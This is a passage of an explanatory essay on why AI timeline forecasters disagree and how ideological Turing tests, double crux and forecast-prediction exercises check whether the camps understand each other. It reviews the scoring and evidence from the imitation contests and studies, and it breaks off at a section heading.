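# Ideological Turing Tests and Predicting the Opposing Camp's Forecasts

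## Why forecasters test whether they understand each other

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. It is usually a probability distribution over years, giving the chance that this happens by 2030, by 2040 and so on. Many timelines concern transformative AI, a loose term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who have worked on the question for years and read much the same research give dates decades apart.

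Some researchers have responded by testing how well the forecasters understand each other. In an ideological Turing test, a person writes as if they belonged to the other side, and judges try to tell their writing from that of real members. In another exercise, people predict the other side's forecasts. Both exercises check whether people understand the view they reject, which is easy to take for granted, but they don't show who is right about AI.

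### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest published timelines. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. By this they mean, roughly, that an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

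The Forecasting Research Institute gets much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from a standing panel of domain experts and superforecasters. The experts are chosen for their knowledge of a subject such as AI rather than for a forecasting record, while the superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters earned that record mostly on short-range political and economic questions, and Hadshar warns in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is little evidence on whether it carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on answers from April and May, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts put a quarter of their probability before 2039 and another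 quarter after 2065.

Those years assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% only some time after that. This is a crude estimate, since the answers are medians of separate questions. The public forecasting site Metaculus is somewhere in between. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the site's average, as of February 2026, at a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033.

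Each of these forecasts defines the milestone differently. For the institute, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half of the panel must also agree that such a system exists. The AI Futures Project's later milestone requires more skill (that of top experts, on virtually every task), yet the group expects it far sooner. The institute's cost limit and panel vote could each add a few years to its forecast, but together they seem unlikely to add twenty.

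Part of the gap may exist because the panel's forecasts are older. The panel answered months before METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues name that report as the largest single cause of their update. But the gap was already large before the report came out, when the most bullish of them gave the superhuman AI researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

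Forecasters can be said to form two camps when their answers to a question fall into two clusters that are far apart. Camps need not follow professions. Hadshar reports that in a 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median date for a differently defined "advanced AI" was 2060 and the domain experts' was 2046. Four years later, the two professions' medians are three years apart, and both are far from the AI Futures Project's. The spread in forecasts comes from disagreement as well as uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) split the variation in experts' forecasts across all the panel's early questions into each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people. Each accounted for about half, so much of the spread would remain even if every expert became certain of their own central estimate.

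### Why waiting and arguing have not settled it

A forecast for 2027 can settle the dispute within about a year only if the short-timeline camp turns out to be right. Suppose one forecaster gives expert-beating AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 2%. If it arrives, that outcome was 25 times likelier on the first forecaster's view, and the argument is more or less over. If it doesn't, that outcome was only about twice as likely on the second forecaster's view (98% against 50%), which is weak evidence. The first forecaster can reasonably move the date back a little and otherwise keep the same view. A forecaster with a median of 2050 is even harder to prove wrong.

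Argument has not done much better in the cases where someone has measured its effect. The most careful attempt concerned AI risk, not timelines. In 2023, a group worried about AI and a group of skeptics spent eight weeks on each other's reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the skeptics.

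The worried group moved five percentage points and the skeptics two hundredths of a point, but that difference is partly an effect of the scale. Small probabilities are easier to compare in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). By Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength adds the same amount to a person's log odds wherever that person starts, which is not true of percentage points. In log odds, the worried group moved by 0.29, from −1.10 to −1.39, and the skeptics by 0.18, from −6.91 to −6.72, so the two movements were of the same order. The gap between the groups shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but by only 8% in log odds. With timelines, the scale applies to the chance of arrival by some fixed year. Going from 1% to 3% by 2028 is about as big a change as going from 50% to 75%.

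There is less evidence about timelines themselves. Hadshar found that over the four months of the 2022 tournament, the spread of median dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38% among the superforecasters and widened by 35% among the domain experts. Only nine domain experts answered that question, so one or two people could account for the widening. Still, it is not what we would expect if discussion reliably brought people together.

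New evidence can change forecasters' views without bringing them closer together, because they can accept the same data and disagree about what follows from it. Anthropic recently published a chart of how much of its research and development work AI does at each of several levels of automation. Lifland and colleagues extend the trend and arrive at late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to have slower effects, sees no sign in the chart that an intelligence explosion is near. He thinks handing tasks to AI is several steps short of automating the whole research process, and that even automating the whole process wouldn't necessarily speed up progress.

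### Cruxes and double crux

One response is to stop arguing about the date and look for whatever is holding the two dates apart. A crux is a proposition such that a person who changed their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. The Center for Applied Rationality, or CFAR, a nonprofit that has run workshops on reasoning, built a conversational technique around the idea and called it double crux. Two people who disagree about a statement A search together for a statement B that meets these conditions:

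- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up on learning that B is false.
- The person who rejects A would accept it on learning that B is true.

CFAR's example is a disagreement about school uniforms. One person wants them because he thinks they make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes, and the other person opposes them. If both would switch sides depending on whether uniforms have that effect, they have found a double crux, which they could then study. The crux should ideally be more concrete than the original disagreement and easier to check. When it isn't, the pair repeat the search, starting from their disagreement about the crux.

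The two people first define their terms, which resolves some disagreements. Each then lists their own cruxes before hearing the other's, and they compare lists. Next, each imagines B settled one way and then the other, to see whether their view of A would change. In *Double Crux*, the version in CFAR's handbook, Sabien counts the exercise as a success when both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about B. The handbook also covers people who differ only in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.

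Timelines are nearly always a case of that sort, and there the if-then statements become conditional probabilities. Here is an invented example. Let A be "AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2035" and let B be "AI that can do all AI research can go on to master other fields without years of collecting new data". Ann and Ben both give A a 60% chance if B is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Ann is 90% sure of B, and Ben gives it 10%. Their forecasts for A are then:

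- Ann: 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5%
- Ben: 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.5%

Their 44-point gap on A comes entirely from their disagreement about B. If B were settled, they would give A the same probability, either 60% or 5% depending on the answer.

Real disputes are rarely this simple. As CFAR acknowledges, a person may have eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough to sustain it, and then no single discovery will shift them much. In the 2023 study of AI risk, one of the best questions participants found that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. CFAR's instructors are more hopeful about the technique in general. According to *Training Regime Day 9*, a lesson in an online series on such methods, they report that they have always found a double crux when they looked for one, though it sometimes took five hours or more. But these instructors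 teach the method and mostly chose the disputes themselves, and Sabien says it has not yet been formally studied. It also requires both parties to be willing to say what would prove them wrong, which is hard for people who have publicly staked their reputations on a predicted date.

### Knowing the arguments, the numbers and what would change a mind

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare the worldview of *AI 2027* with their own, which holds that AI spreads through society at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. They argue that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. If so, a forecaster's feeling of having understood the other camp is weak evidence, and it would be better to have someone else check. Understanding the other camp can mean knowing its arguments, its numbers, or what would change its members'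 minds, and a person can be good at one of these while being poor at the rest.

*AI 2027* shows that someone can understand a team's argument and still get its forecast wrong. A careful reader in the spring of 2025 could have retold the reasoning accurately: AI takes over coding, then AI research, and each generation of systems helps to build the next one faster, until superintelligence arrives. Asked when the team expected this to happen, that reader would naturally have said 2027, the year in the title. But one of the team explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, though 2027 remained his single most likely year, and that other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. (A distribution with a long right tail can easily peak a year or more before its median.) The reader's answer would have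 been too early, by several years for some of the team.

People can usually draw different forecasts from the same argument. Much of the case for short timelines rests on METR's "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that people strongly disagree about how superexponential this trend is, meaning how much faster each doubling comes than the last, and that the choice can lead to vastly different predictions. Suppose the horizon is now eight hours and the milestone is a working year of about 2,000 hours, which is eight doublings away. If every doubling takes six months, AI will reach the milestone in four years. If the first takes six months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, AI will reach it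 in less than two and a half years. Two people could give the same talk about time horizons while assuming different rates of speed-up.

People can also agree on a phrase while having different probabilities in mind. Sabien retells a story about the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, who discovered in the 1950s that colleagues who had all approved the phrase "serious possibility" took it to mean anything from 20% to 80%. The timelines debate uses similarly vague language, and its milestones are ambiguous as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people may be predicting when they talk about timelines, from the development of a system with particular capabilities, through the point after which human decisions no longer matter, to everyone's death. Someone who hears "2027" and assumes the wrong one knows the other person's date but not which event it refers to.

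Anyone can read the number 2050 off the institute's survey without knowing any of the reasons for it.

Knowing what would change an opponent's mind is probably the hardest of these, and it does not follow from the other two. A short-timeline forecaster who can state the case for slow progress fairly, and who would guess 2050 for the panel's median, might still expect METR's report on Anthropic to pull the other camp's dates forward because it did so for their own. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains why it might not have that effect. People with long timelines usually dispute the step from an AI that is superhuman at AI research to one that beats experts at everything, because they expect that step to wait on things like data from other fields. METR measured progress toward the superhuman AI researcher. On that account, more measurements of how fast AI companies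 are speeding up will leave the long-timeline camp roughly where it is, but a system that did most of its learning in AI research and then turned out to be expert in some field with little data might move it a good deal. Narayanan gives a similar warning about his own view. He expects no sudden jump even if AI comes to do every separate task in most cognitive jobs, so he would see a chart of task automation reaching 100% as matching his forecast.

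## The ideological Turing test and how it is scored

The ideological Turing test checks whether someone knows the other camp's arguments. It came from a dispute about American politics, and most tests since then have been about politics or religion. None of the contests in this section was about AI risk or AI timelines, but a contest between timeline camps would face the same design and scoring problems.

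### Krugman's claim and Caplan's reply

In the interview *Books that Inspired a Liberal Economist*, Paul Krugman, an economist and liberal columnist at the New York Times, told Roell that liberals can explain what conservatives think because they pay attention to them, but that conservatives can't explain what liberals think. He thought the same was true within economics, where in his experience fierce opponents of Keynes could not even explain a Keynesian argument, but he offered no data for either claim.

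Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist, answered on Econlib on June 20, 2011. He suspected that Krugman had it backwards, at least among people with PhDs, but he also saw a way to test the claim. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Caplan put a political opponent in the machine's place:

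1. Caplan joins a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who have PhDs in social science.
2. Liberal readers question all six for an hour.
3. The readers vote on which of the six isn't really a liberal.
4. Krugman then does the same among five libertarian PhDs, with libertarian readers asking the questions and voting.

Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He expected the same of any libertarian with a PhD from a top-ten program, because students there have to learn Keynesian economics but can easily avoid learning what libertarians think. Krugman did not accept, according to Libresco's *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument* (2013).

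Caplan set no pass mark because he only wanted to compare two imitators. A pass mark should start from what random guessing would produce. With six people in the room, a voter who guesses at random picks the imitator one time in six, so an imitator whom nobody can detect will still fool only about 83% of voters. An imitator who fools 80% has therefore done slightly worse than an undetectable one.

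Caplan called the ability to pass "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He also thought a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if nearly everyone who learns to explain it ends up agreeing with it, as he believed happens with free trade. He admitted that this criterion is imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views. He also wanted the comparison to be fair, since it would prove little if Krugman couldn't explain Robert Nozick's political philosophy, which isn't Krugman's field. By the same rule, a contest on timelines shouldn't match a full-time AI forecaster against a generalist who has read about AI for a few weeks.

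### From signed posts to anonymous contests

The chat room never happened in that form, but within days bloggers began publishing, under their own names, imitations of their opponents. Caplan, who wrote one himself as a conservative, collected examples on Econlib (2011). He listed a piece by the liberal economist Brad DeLong as an imitation of a follower of Nozick, though one reader thought DeLong was only mocking the view. Another reader objected that none of this was a Turing test because everyone knew who had written what.

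Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, ran into that problem. He wrote a signed defense of liberalism, and more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test*, he blamed this partly on readers knowing that he was a libertarian, which made them wary. He had also avoided the harsh language that many committed liberals use about opponents, and had spent much of the piece answering objections in advance. The physicist Sean Carroll, in Preposterous Universe's *The Atheism/Religion Turing Test* (2011), thought Somin did okay, but noticed that his liberal sometimes seemed to argue more against libertarianism than for liberalism.

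Somin's other difficulty was that liberals disagree with each other. He imitated a liberal with utilitarian leanings who respects mainstream economics, the kind most like himself. He admitted that a left-wing communitarian who thinks economics is overrated would have been harder to imitate. Someone imitating the long-timeline camp would likewise have to choose between stressing the slow spread of technology and stressing the need for new data.

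Leah Libresco, then an atheist blogger, made the test anonymous. She first looked for a single Christian blogger to play against, and Caplan passed on her call at Econlib (2011), but the plan grew into a contest. As Carroll described it on Preposterous Universe, she wrote one list of questions for atheists and one for Christians, recruited people from both groups, and had them all answer both lists. She then posted the answers without names, and readers took a survey on which ones they thought were sincere. Caplan voted too, and reported on Econlib (2011) that he wasn't more than 80% sure of any answer.

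This design hides who the writers are, but it gives up the hour of questions. In another Econlib post (2011), Caplan had already predicted that questions about current events, political moods he had never felt, and the latest vocabulary would unmask him. He also worried that, if asked for arguments, he would get carried away and argue for things that real members take for granted. When everyone answers the same list in writing, an imitator can look things up and a suspicious judge can't follow up. Libresco saw this drawback and wrote in *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (Patheos, 2012) that she would love to try chat logs instead of essays.

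### What Libresco's judges decided

For the Christian round of 2011, Libresco posted fifteen entries, some by Christians and some by atheists posing as Christians. The judges were 93 Christian and 85 atheist readers, and Patheos' *Christian Round Winners* gives the share of each group that accepted each entry as Christian. Her list labels one author as both atheist and Christian. Without that entry, the averages are:

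| Entries | Accepted by Christian judges | Accepted by atheist judges |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by Christians | 59% | 53% |
| 6 by atheists | 49% | 55% |

Christian judges accepted the real Christians about nine points more often than the imitators, but atheist judges accepted the imitators slightly more often, so as a group they could not pick out the fakes. The result therefore depends on who votes. Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* defines the test as fooling "outside observers". The atheists of 2011 would have passed as a group by that standard, although Christians easily spotted some of them. Caplan's version had members of the imitated group vote, and Libresco likewise counted only that group's votes when she named the winners.

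The averages don't show how much individual writers differed. Libresco's own imitation convinced 78% of the Christian judges, more than any real Christian did. Kat, the best of the real Christians, convinced 76% but took first place because Libresco ranked entries by how sure the judges were, and more of them were sure about Kat. Two other atheists convinced only 23% and 27%, and one real Christian convinced only 30%.

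In 2012, seven Christians and six atheists each wrote one honest entry and one imitation (Patheos' *[Turing 2012] Pencils Down, Masks Off* (2012)). The real Christians did better this time. According to Patheos' *Christian Round Winners [Turing 2012]* (2012), the top three entries were all sincere, accepted by 88%, 86% and 85% of Christian judges, while the three best imitations got 68%, 60% and 38%. But the judges also rejected two real Christians, who got 35% and 21%. Libresco wondered whether her Christian readers, who tended to be fairly conservative, had failed to recognize other kinds of Christians.

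The 2013 atheist round had the opposite result. In Patheos' *Atheist Round Winners [Turing 2013]* (2013), Libresco ranked eleven entries by how many atheist judges called them very likely to be genuine. Two Catholics came first and second, ahead of all five real atheists. They convinced 74% and 70% of the judges, counting everyone who rated them at least likely to be atheists. Only six entries, including these two, convinced more than half the judges by that looser count, so at least one real atheist did not.

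### Comparing imitators with sincere members

An imitator's acceptance rate means little by itself, because judges who believe everybody will pass every imitator, and suspicious judges will reject many real members. In the 2013 atheist round, 70% was enough to come second, while in the 2012 Christian round an imitator with 68% was 20 points behind the winner. The useful measure is the gap between the rates at which the same judges accept sincere entries and imitations.

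People who report results often give the pass rate for imitations but leave out the rate for real believers. *Intellectual Turing Test* (ozymandias, 2016) announced a contest on social justice for a blog with readers on both sides. One supporter of social justice came second with an imitation of an opponent that 75% of readers believed. That figure would mean more next to the rates for real opponents. According to Amptoons' *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, the same entrant's honest essay tied for the most doubted of those by real supporters, perhaps because it was short and hurried.

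The gap also needs a margin of error, and with few judges the margin is huge. Here is an invented example. Twenty members of a camp read an essay by a real member, and 14 of them (70%) accept it. Another twenty read an imitation, and 11 (55%) accept it. The gap is 15 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 20) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side, from roughly −15 to +45. Zero lies inside the interval, so the organizer can truthfully report that the judges did not tell the two essays apart. But a gap of 40 points also lies inside it, and an imitator who trails a real member by 40 points is not much of an imitator. So "not told apart" is weak evidence that the essays are indistinguishable. It may only mean that the organizer ran out of judges.

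With about 80 judges for each essay, the same percentages would be just enough to rule out a gap of zero. Showing that any gap is negligible takes more judges, and the organizer has to decide beforehand how small a gap counts as negligible. If the limit is ten points and judges accept both essays 60% of the time, about 185 judges per essay are needed for the whole interval to fit between −10 and +10.

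It is hard to find that many judges and keep them. In 2012, Libresco gave each entry its own survey, and the number of judges fell steeply from the early entries to the later ones as readers got tired. Finding judges is also harder for timeline camps because they are much smaller than religions.

More judges don't make up for a shortage of writers, either. Libresco had enough Christian judges in 2011 to measure each entry fairly well, but her sample of atheists was only six volunteers, with scores from 23% to 78%. If we treat the writers as the sample, the 95% interval for the nine-point gap in the table runs from about −14 to +32. The contest shows that Libresco was good at passing as a Christian, but it is weak evidence about whether atheists in general can.

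Later organizers improved the design. In a 2015 contest between vegetarians and meat eaters, *Vegetarian/Omnivore Ideological Turing Test Judging Round!*, the organizer flipped one coin to decide which diet an entry should defend and another to decide whether it would be genuine. The judges gave each entry a probability of being genuine, so their ratings also recorded how confident they were. A reader doubted that the topic suited the test, because meat eaters have no shared doctrine to imitate and the two groups don't care equally about the question. Psychologists have since used the format in experiments, including one with 746 paid judges in Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*.

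### Steelmen, restatements and devil's advocates

The ideological Turing test is easy to confuse with other exercises in which people speak for a view they don't hold. Two invented forecasters, Clara and Dev, may help show the difference. Clara's median year for AI that beats experts at everything is 2055, and Dev's is 2029. Clara thinks AI learned to program quickly because a computer can check a program in seconds, whereas in medicine or construction it can take years to find out whether an idea worked.

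If Dev steelmans long timelines, he builds the strongest case for them that he can, and he may well leave out Clara's argument. He might find her point about slow feedback weak and argue instead that shortages of chips and electricity will stall progress around 2030. That might be a better argument, but Clara has never believed it. Somin moved toward steelmanning in his signed post. He wrote about absolute poverty rather than income inequality partly because he thought liberals had a much stronger case there, and he conceded that many liberals might disagree.

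Dev could also tell Clara what he thinks her view is and let her correct him. He says she expects medical AI to be slow because clinical trials take years. She replies that simulations might replace some trials, but nobody will trust the simulations until someone has checked them against real patients. He tries again, and stops when she agrees. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Carl Rogers recommended that nobody in a dispute argue their own side before restating the last speaker's ideas and feelings to that speaker's satisfaction. Anatol Rapoport, who studied conflict mathematically, included a similar step in his method for debates. A reader's comment on Econlib describes debates at the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking, in which each debater had to interview the opponent and then restate the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction.

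Restatement needs no panel of judges, and Dev probably learns more from it than from a vote. But it is easier to pass, because Clara supplies the content and may approve Dev's version to be polite or to get on with the argument.

Unlike an ideological Turing test, devil's advocacy is meant to expose the weaknesses in a position. Before publishing their 2029 forecast, Dev's colleagues tell him to attack it. He can use whichever objections weaken it most, such as slow feedback, chip shortages or a mistake in the data, even if no one holds all of them.

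For an ideological Turing test, Dev writes an unsigned essay as a long-timeline forecaster, and judges from that camp read it alongside essays by real members. He needs to include the point about slow feedback, but also things Clara never spelled out, such as how she would explain AI's latest success in mathematics and which assumptions she takes for granted. She isn't there to correct him, and the judges have no reason to be polite. He also has to sound like a member, and people disagree about whether that has much to do with understanding.

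### Which habit is better

Rationalists, the community around the discussion site LessWrong, disagree about whether people should make a habit of steelmanning or of passing the other side's test. Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, thinks steelmanning is occasionally useful but doesn't belong in most arguments. He argues that what a person believes is a question of fact, and that replacing the belief with a better one makes the question harder to answer. He would rather people learn about the subject itself, look for cruxes and try to pass each other's tests. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who complains that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who makes an exception for people who openly offer a steelman to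 show their own assumptions.

Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, replies that he usually wants to learn about the world, not other people's views of it. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception and doesn't think he needs to. Nor does he want critics to pass a test on his views before they point out his mistakes, since that would make it harder for them to tell him. He thinks he would be foolish not to repair a flawed criticism if he can see how, just as a programmer accepts a colleague's suggestion with changes. Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, is also happy to take whatever is useful from other people's thinking.

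Davis and Bensinger disagree less than their titles suggest. Davis concedes that some people who think they are improving an argument make it worse, and that they should try the test first. Bensinger cares only whether someone can correctly describe the other person's beliefs and reasoning, not whether they can copy the jargon. This standard doesn't require fooling anyone, and is closer to Rogers's restatement than to Caplan's chat room.

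Davis seems right if you only want to know when AI will arrive. The argument about chips and electricity deserves an answer whether or not Clara believes it. But it explains little about why she and Dev disagree. Dev could spend a month showing that there will be plenty of chips, and her median would still be 2055. If he thought he had refuted her, he might conclude that she was being stubborn.

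## What passing or failing an ideological Turing test shows

People who run or recommend ideological Turing tests usually assume that someone who passes understands the other side and someone who fails does not. According to LessWrong's page on the test, passing is a sign of understanding an opposing ideology "on a deep level". If a good mimic can pass without understanding anything, a pass is weak evidence of understanding. A failure is also weak evidence if judges reject people who know the arguments but get the tone wrong. The relevant experiments are about politics, diet and vaccination, not AI risk or AI timelines.

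### What pretending does to the pretender

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, used the test as a treatment to see whether posing as an opponent makes people dislike their opponents less. The 203 participants were mostly liberal students at a large American university, and the issues included abortion rights and student debt relief. In the debate sessions, the experimenters paired people who agreed on an issue and told one of them, chosen at random, to argue the opposite side. Both prepared for 25 minutes and then debated for another 25 in an anonymous text chat. In the writing sessions, participants each wrote an essay alone, and half of them argued for the side they opposed.

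Participants then judged who was pretending and who had argued better in each other's debates and essays. Anyone who convinced most of their judges on both counts earned a $24 bonus or the equivalent in course credit, so pretenders had a reason both to sound like real believers and to argue well.

The experimenters asked people what they thought of the issue and how warmly they felt toward people on each side, before the session, right after it and about two weeks later. They measured animosity by the colder of the two warmth ratings. The table gives the average changes among people who argued the side they opposed, apparently in standard deviations. A positive change means warmer feelings, or an opinion closer to the other side's.

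| | Warmth, right after | Warmth, two weeks later | Opinion, right after | Opinion, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (75 people) | +0.26 | +0.37 | +0.61 | +0.50 |
| Writing (25 people) | +0.45 | −0.15 | +0.91 | +0.73 |

The standard deviation of warmth was about 20 points on a 100-point scale, so the debaters were still roughly seven points warmer after two weeks, whereas the writers' gain had disappeared.

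Gamba and colleagues conclude that debating makes the warmer feelings last. They may be right, but only 13 of the writers answered the later survey, and participants weren't randomly assigned to debate or write. The debates also took place in 2023 and early 2024, while the writing sessions came shortly after the 2024 presidential election. The experimenters did randomize which side each person argued. Two weeks later, debaters who had argued the other side were 0.21 standard deviations warmer than those who had argued their own (95% interval −0.14 to 0.55), so the pretending itself may have added no warmth. The effect on opinions is clearer. Right after the session, debaters who had argued the other side had moved toward it by 0.42 standard deviations more than those who had argued their own, and the difference among writers was 0.79.

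Participants whom the judges found authentic changed their opinions about as much as those whom they didn't, and the experimenters suspect that the preparation matters more than the performance. They don't report how often judges caught the pretenders, and they didn't test what anyone had learned about the other side. The participants' opinions shifted after coming up with arguments for a view they had been assigned. A forecaster who spends an hour posing as a member of the other camp could change their own predicted date for the same reason, so an organizer should collect everyone's own forecasts beforehand.

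### Most people can pass an easy test

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) wanted to measure open-mindedness without relying on asking people how open-minded they are. They recruited 100 people from each side of three British disputes: Brexit, Covid vaccines and veganism. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might. Another 1,200 people then rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had written them. An imitation passed if a rater from the imitated side scored it at least as high as that side's average score for its own members' reasons, rounded to the nearest point.

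By that standard, 71% of the imitations passed on veganism, about 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines, and the two sides of each dispute did about equally well. But the standard was sometimes very easy to meet. Non-vegans gave even other non-vegans' reasons an average score of only 4.49, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan could pass as a non-vegan by leaving the rater indifferent. When a pass required the rater to agree or strongly agree, the vegans' pass rate fell to 32% while the non-vegans' stayed at 71%. The average scores are more informative here. Imitations scored lower than sincere reasons for all six positions, by between 0.03 points (vegans posing as non-vegans) and 0.75 points (vaccine opponents posing as supporters).

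Brand and colleagues also found that people who passed thought better of their opponents. Under the stricter rule, 70% of those who passed on veganism rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the other rule, the figures were 58% and 56%. Non-vegans passed under the stricter rule far more often than vegans, so the large gap probably reflects which side people were on more than how well they understood the other side. On Brexit, those who passed and those who failed differed by only three percentage points in how often they rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant.

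People who said they often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. If passing took deep understanding, we would expect reading and discussion to help. How much people say they read may be a poor guide to what they learned, but nearly everyone may also already know three reasons for Brexit.

The raters in that study only said whether they agreed with what they read and were not asked to spot fakes. The researchers had also already removed the sarcasm and insults that many writers put into their imitations. Experimental History describes a more direct test, in which 902 Democrats and Republicans wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, and half of them were lying. Readers from the imitated party did no better than chance at telling who was lying. Strong partisans did as well at it as moderates, and the writers could not predict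 which of their statements would succeed.

A statistical model could tell the real statements from the fakes about 70% of the time, so they did differ, but human readers couldn't see the difference. The task was also easy, since every American adult has heard what Democrats and Republicans say about abortion and immigration. In a study of Obamacare by Mike Yeomans, people were bad at posing as supporters or opponents. Experimental History cites that study as a contrast and suggests, without being sure, that the choice of issue may explain the different results. Most people know the arguments over AI timelines much less well than either party's slogans, so an outsider would probably struggle to imitate them, but the people who would enter a contest on AI timelines have been reading each other's work for years.

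### People misjudge groups they can imitate

Older studies suggest that people understand their opponents less well. In 1972, Robyn Dawes, Singer and Lemons asked students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War to write statements that a typical hawk and a typical dove would endorse. Other hawks and doves then accepted or rejected the statements meant for their own side. According to a summary by the psychologist Clark McCauley, which Caplan quotes on Econlib, each side rejected more of the statements written by its opponents than of those written by its own members. Brand's average scores, from half a century later, suggest the same difficulty in representing the other side.

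In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012), 2,212 Americans filled in a questionnaire about moral concerns, either as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. The real liberals cared more than conservatives about compassion and fairness, and the real conservatives cared more about loyalty, authority and purity. Participants knew the direction of these differences but overestimated their size. Both liberals and conservatives exaggerated when describing their own side as well as the other.

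Both sides therefore made the same kind of error, though liberals' errors were somewhat larger, and they were the least accurate about both groups. This counts against Krugman's claim that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals. It also gives little support to Caplan's opposite suspicion, because he was talking about people with PhDs, and the two sides did about equally well in the newer imitation studies.

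People can pass as conservatives while being wrong about conservatives because passing only requires portraying one believable member of the group. Filling in the questionnaire correctly requires knowing how common each attitude is and how strongly people hold it. A Democrat who greatly overestimates how much Republicans care about authority can still write a convincing Republican, because some Republicans do care about it that much and a 100-word text doesn't have to include an estimate of how many do.

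An exaggerated picture of the other side may help someone pass the test. If judges share the stereotype, they will accept an imitator who fits it and reject a real member who doesn't. Something like this may have happened in Libresco's 2012 contest, where Christian judges rejected two of the seven real Christians.

### Passing by rote

In 2014, the economist Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion that a person could pass an ideological Turing test by memorizing. He compared this to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about someone who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Smith thought that no rulebook could cover everything an intelligent person might have to say, but that an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers. His example was the Austrian school of economics, which starts from the axiom that humans act. If asked to defend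 the axiom, he could reword a passage from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes the school, even though the passage made no sense to him. He thought judges from that school might well pick him over a sincere believer who had studied the website less carefully.

Smith also mentioned Alan Sokal, the physicist who published a deliberately nonsensical article in a cultural studies journal. One of Smith's readers replied that the editors had wanted the article because a physicist had written it. If so, Sokal never passed as one of them. Another reader argued that reciting the right things convincingly enough is understanding, which seems wrong to me as a rule for ideologies.

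 It would follow that Smith understood the axiom all along, although he could do nothing with it except repeat it.

A reader gave a better reply, that students can also memorize their way through exams, and this isn't treated as a reason to abolish them. Another reader added that mathematics professors deal with memorization by changing a problem enough that the memorized answer no longer fits. Judges can do the same if they can ask questions, as in Caplan's chat room, but not if they only read an essay. Essays have also become easier to fake, because anyone can now get a chatbot to write a fluent case for long timelines. Gamba and colleagues let their participants prepare with language models.

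A timeline contest could follow the professors' example by asking each entrant, live, how the other camp would respond to an AI result published that morning. Old essays would offer little to copy, so an entrant who understood the camp's reasoning would be better able to work out an answer than one who had only memorized them. Real members might still give a slightly different answer later.

### Failing despite knowing the arguments

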